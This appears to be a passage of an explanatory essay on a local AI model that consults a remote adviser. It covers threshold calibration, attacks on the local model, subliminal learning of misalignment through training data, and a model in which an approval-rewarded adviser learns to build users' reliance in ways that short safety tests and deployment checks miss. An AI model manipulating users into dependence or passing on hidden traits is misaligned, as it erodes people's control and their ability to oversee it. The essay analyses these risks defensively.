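All these results measure task success with an adviser that was meant to help. An executor that ignores advice fails more often in such a test, but ignoring advice might protect it from a hostile adviser. ARIA also learns from graded outcomes, but the joinery firm may not find out for years whether it charged the right tax. A fixed trigger is more dependable for that question. Ordinary software can require a consultation whenever the delivery address is abroad, whether or not the local model detects a problem.

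### Bounding the errors the local model makes alone

Most tasks have no such obvious trigger, so the assistant needs a confidence threshold above which it answers alone. Even a strict threshold does not guarantee a low error rate. *Conformal Cascade* (2026) points out that no formula converts a raw confidence cutoff into an error rate, because the error rate depends on how confidence relates to correctness in the tasks that arrive.

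The firm can instead choose the threshold from data. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) and *From Deferral to Learning* (2025) describe versions of the following procedure.

1. Set a maximum error rate, such as 1%.
2. Collect past tasks with known right answers that played no part in training. Record the local model's answer and confidence for each.
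3. Start with the strictest threshold. Count the answers it would accept and how many of them are wrong, then calculate an upper limit on the true error rate.
4. If the limit is within the maximum, try the next lower threshold. Stop at the first one that fails and use the last one that passed.
5. If even the strictest threshold fails, always ask.

Suppose 500 answers pass the chosen threshold and all of them are right. If the true error rate were p, the chance of seeing no errors would be (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.6%, so the firm can say with 95% confidence that the error rate among accepted answers is below 0.6%. Five errors among the 500 would raise the limit to about 2.1%.

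The fixed order of testing matters because if the firm tried many thresholds and picked whichever looked best, one might pass by luck, and the 95% guarantee would no longer hold.

The bound covers only the answers the local model gives alone. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) notes that each stage's contribution to the total risk depends on its error rate and on the share of tasks it accepts. If the local model answers 80% of the firm's tasks with an error rate of 0.6%, it gets 0.48% of all tasks wrong. If the remote model answers the other 20% with an error rate of 10%, it gets 2% of all tasks wrong, about four times as many.

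The bound also limits only the average error rate across accepted tasks. If one accepted task in 200 is a foreign sale, the local model could get the tax wrong on every one and still have an error rate of only 0.5%. The firm could calibrate a separate threshold for foreign sales, but it would need several hundred past examples with known answers, which a nine-person firm won't have.

The guarantee no longer holds if the work changes. Suppose the firm starts selling to hotels, and hotel tasks come to make up a tenth of those the local model accepts. If the model gets 30% of them wrong, the overall error rate rises to 0.9 × 0.6% + 0.1 × 30%, or about 3.5%, even if the error rate on the old tasks stays at 0.6%. *RouteNLP* (2026) recommends using calibrated thresholds only as a starting point and monitoring the system in use. The firm could have its accountant recheck a random sample of the answers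 that the local model gave without advice.

Deliberate attacks are worse than drift because a thief who finds one kind of letter that makes the local model confident and wrong can send only letters of that kind, and the error rate on those could be 100%. An attacker might also try to make the assistant ask more often. A letter full of confusing legal language could push its confidence below the threshold, so that it sends the customer's file to the remote provider.

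### Learning to use an adviser

So far both models have stayed fixed, but developers also train them to work together. According to *Ask Your Advisor*, Kon and colleagues (2026) trained a small software-engineering model in SWE-Protégé to recognise when it needs an expert and to act on the expert's guidance. Such training addresses both weaknesses that ARIA exposed, asking too rarely and ignoring good advice.

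Training with only helpful advisers could also make the local model a worse judge of advice, because it rewards the model for following all of it. Developers could preserve some of the model's judgement by including bad advice in the training and rewarding the model for rejecting it.

The adviser can also learn from the executor's failures. In *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation*, Koyluoglu (2026) trained a small adviser for an executor that stayed unchanged. In the main experiment, the adviser had eight billion parameters and the executor was a leading financial research agent, so the weaker model advised the stronger one.

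Koyluoglu first ran the executor on tasks with known answers and sorted its failures into a fixed list of errors and remedies. The executor then attempted each task under several strategies, and a teacher model that could see the grades wrote the advice that would have helped most. Finally, the small adviser learned to write such advice from the task alone. The research agent's score rose from 52.9% to 56.6%. In a simulated shop, a four-billion-parameter executor completed 3.8% of its tasks without advice and 23.2% with it.

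For the firm, the roles would be reversed. A remote provider could use logs of the assistant's mistakes to tailor its advice to the assistant, but a hostile provider could use the same logs to learn which bad advice the assistant fails to notice. Koyluoglu's format offers some protection, because most of the advice is chosen from fixed lists, which the firm could review in advance as it would a menu of customer remedies.

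### Training the local model on remote outputs

Paying for the same kind of advice every week is wasteful, so the firm may want its local model to learn from the advice. *From Deferral to Learning* describes a system in which the weak model reuses strategies the strong model supplied earlier. The firm could go further and train the local model on thousands of the remote model's answers. It would probably filter out wrong or suspicious answers first, but that may not be enough to make the training safe.

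Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) found in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* that a model can pick up a trait from data unrelated to that trait, which they call subliminal learning. They told a teacher model to prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out everything except numbers in the right format. A student model trained on these sequences named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

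Harmful traits also passed from teacher to student. In an experiment by Cloud and colleagues, the teacher was a version of GPT-4.1 that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. It wrote solutions to school mathematics problems, and the researchers removed all wrong answers and signs of misalignment. A student trained on the remaining solutions gave misaligned answers to about 8% of neutral questions, some of them endorsing violence, compared with less than 1% for students of normal teachers.

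The effect appeared only when the teacher and student started from the same model or closely matched ones. Cloud and colleagues prove that, if both start with the same parameters, a small enough training step towards the teacher's outputs generally also moves the student towards the teacher's trait, whatever the outputs are about. Reading the same number sequences in a prompt, without training on them, didn't change a model's preferences, which is reassuring for a firm whose local model reads advice but never trains on it.

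Later studies have reached different conclusions about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found it only with LoRA, an efficient training method that leaves the original parameters unchanged and adds a small set of new ones. The effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the prompt. One student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in its training, but in only 12.9% without it, close to the untrained model's 8.9%.

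In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) did find transfer when they trained all the parameters of a small model. They also found much weaker transfer between models with different starting parameters, training data, sizes and designs. The table shows how often a student's preference was stronger than that of every comparison student whose teacher lacked that preference, and the typical increase in those cases.

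| Teacher and student | Runs above every comparison student | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Other results on number sequences fit this pattern. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer from an OLMo teacher to a Qwen student. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) used a million sequences from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. A Llama student trained on them named the cat in a few percent of its answers, compared with 57 to 80% for a Qwen student. That paper also cites earlier findings that natural language carries traits between model families more readily than numbers do, and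 the firm would be training on natural language. Repeated rounds of training don't seem to keep strengthening traits. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), traits mostly faded or held steady from one generation to the next.

The firm can therefore lower the risk considerably by choosing a local model from a different family than the remote one. The local model will probably still learn the ordinary content of the answers, including their mistakes. If the remote model misunderstands the tax on installed goods, the local model can pick up that error from what the answers say, without any hidden signal.

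### Reliance that grows with use

An adviser can gain influence even if nobody trains the local model. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models a person who consults an AI that can only talk. Reliance, r, is the share of the person's actions that follow the advice. After each message it becomes

new r = (1 − d) × r + g × (1 − r)

where d is how quickly reliance fades and g is how strongly the message builds it. A plain answer has a g of zero, while flattery or encouragement to ask again raises it. If reliance starts at zero, never fades, and every message has a g of 0.01, the person follows the advice 63% of the time after 100 messages.

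Suppose training rewards the adviser for approval, and people approve more of an adviser they already rely on. In Oberman's example, a message that builds reliance loses 0.1 points of approval now because it is slightly less useful. But it also raises reliance by 0.01, which adds about 0.01 points in each later round. The adviser values each round 5% less than the one before.

In a conversation of 15 rounds, a first message that builds reliance can increase the reward in the 14 later rounds. The discounted gain is 0.097 points, less than the 0.1 points lost by sending that message, so the best strategy is always to give the plain answer. With 16 rounds the gain is 0.102 points, and building reliance becomes the better strategy. The model and its rewards are the same in both cases, so a safety test with short conversations could miss the behaviour.

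A check at deployment is inadequate for a related reason. A reviewer might confirm that no single message can change the person's behaviour by more than the current level of reliance. In this model that is always true of every message, so the check passes even as reliance rises.

Oberman analyses two safeguards. An externally imposed cap on reliance limits how much more control the person can lose, but while reliance is below the cap, the adviser may still have a reason to increase it. Resetting the relationship often enough removes that reason, but doesn't limit the adviser's influence on someone who trusts it from the start. Neither safeguard reverses changes caused by earlier advice.

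Only part of this applies to a local model. Oberman assumes that the person either follows the advice or does what they would have done alone. A local model often adapts advice into a new plan, and once the advice is in its context, it may have no plan left that the advice hasn't influenced. Its parameters also don't change through use, so its habits can't drift between sessions as a person's can. If the firm clears the assistant's memory, the local model returns to exactly its earlier state.

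Reliance can still build up in the rest of the system. The assistant may save old advice in its notes, the firm may train the local model on it, and the owner may loosen the rules after a year without visible problems. A provider that earns money from each consultation has a commercial reason to encourage all of this. The firm can reset the notes and the model, but it can't reset the owner's trust in the system. Oberman also leaves out the loss of skill through disuse. If nobody at the firm has checked an invoice by hand for two years, no cap or reset would restore their ability to do it.

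### When the local model is still an independent check

A local model that has learned from its adviser may give better answers but be less useful for checking the adviser. Suppose, out of 100 tax questions, the remote model gets 10 wrong and the local model gets 20 wrong, and their errors are independent. On average, the local model is right on 8 of the 10 questions the remote model gets wrong, so comparing their answers reveals 8 of the 10 mistakes.

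The firm then trains the local model on the remote model's answers. The local model now gets only 12 questions wrong, but it shares 9 of these mistakes with the remote model.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Local model's wrong answers | 20 | 12 |
| Wrong answers shared with the remote model | 2 | 9 |
| Remote model's mistakes that a comparison reveals | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

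These numbers are invented, and the subliminal learning experiments measured preferences and misalignment, not shared factual mistakes. Still, the firm would see the improvement in the first row at once but would notice the loss in the last row only if it tested for it.

The local model's independence from the remote one depends on what it has learned. A controller such as ARIA changes neither model, so their errors stay the same. Training the local model to act on guidance may make it follow that guidance too readily, even if its unaided answers stay independent. Training it on the remote model's answers could make its unaided answers less independent too.

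The firm can measure the change if it keeps a copy of the local model from before the training, without the saved advice. Every few months, the firm gives both versions the same questions, along with advice it knows is wrong. If the trained version accepts much more of the bad advice, the firm should use the old copy as the judge and the trained one only as the executor. The test has to include plausible mistakes that the remote model really makes, because both versions may reject an absurd answer.

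Each round of training also invalidates the calibrated threshold, because the retrained model has different errors and different confidence. The firm has to repeat the calibration with correct answers from its accountant or another independent source. If it uses the remote model's answers instead, it will only measure how often the two models disagree. A local model that had learned to copy all the remote model's answers, mistakes included, would then get a perfect score, and the assistant would stop asking for advice.
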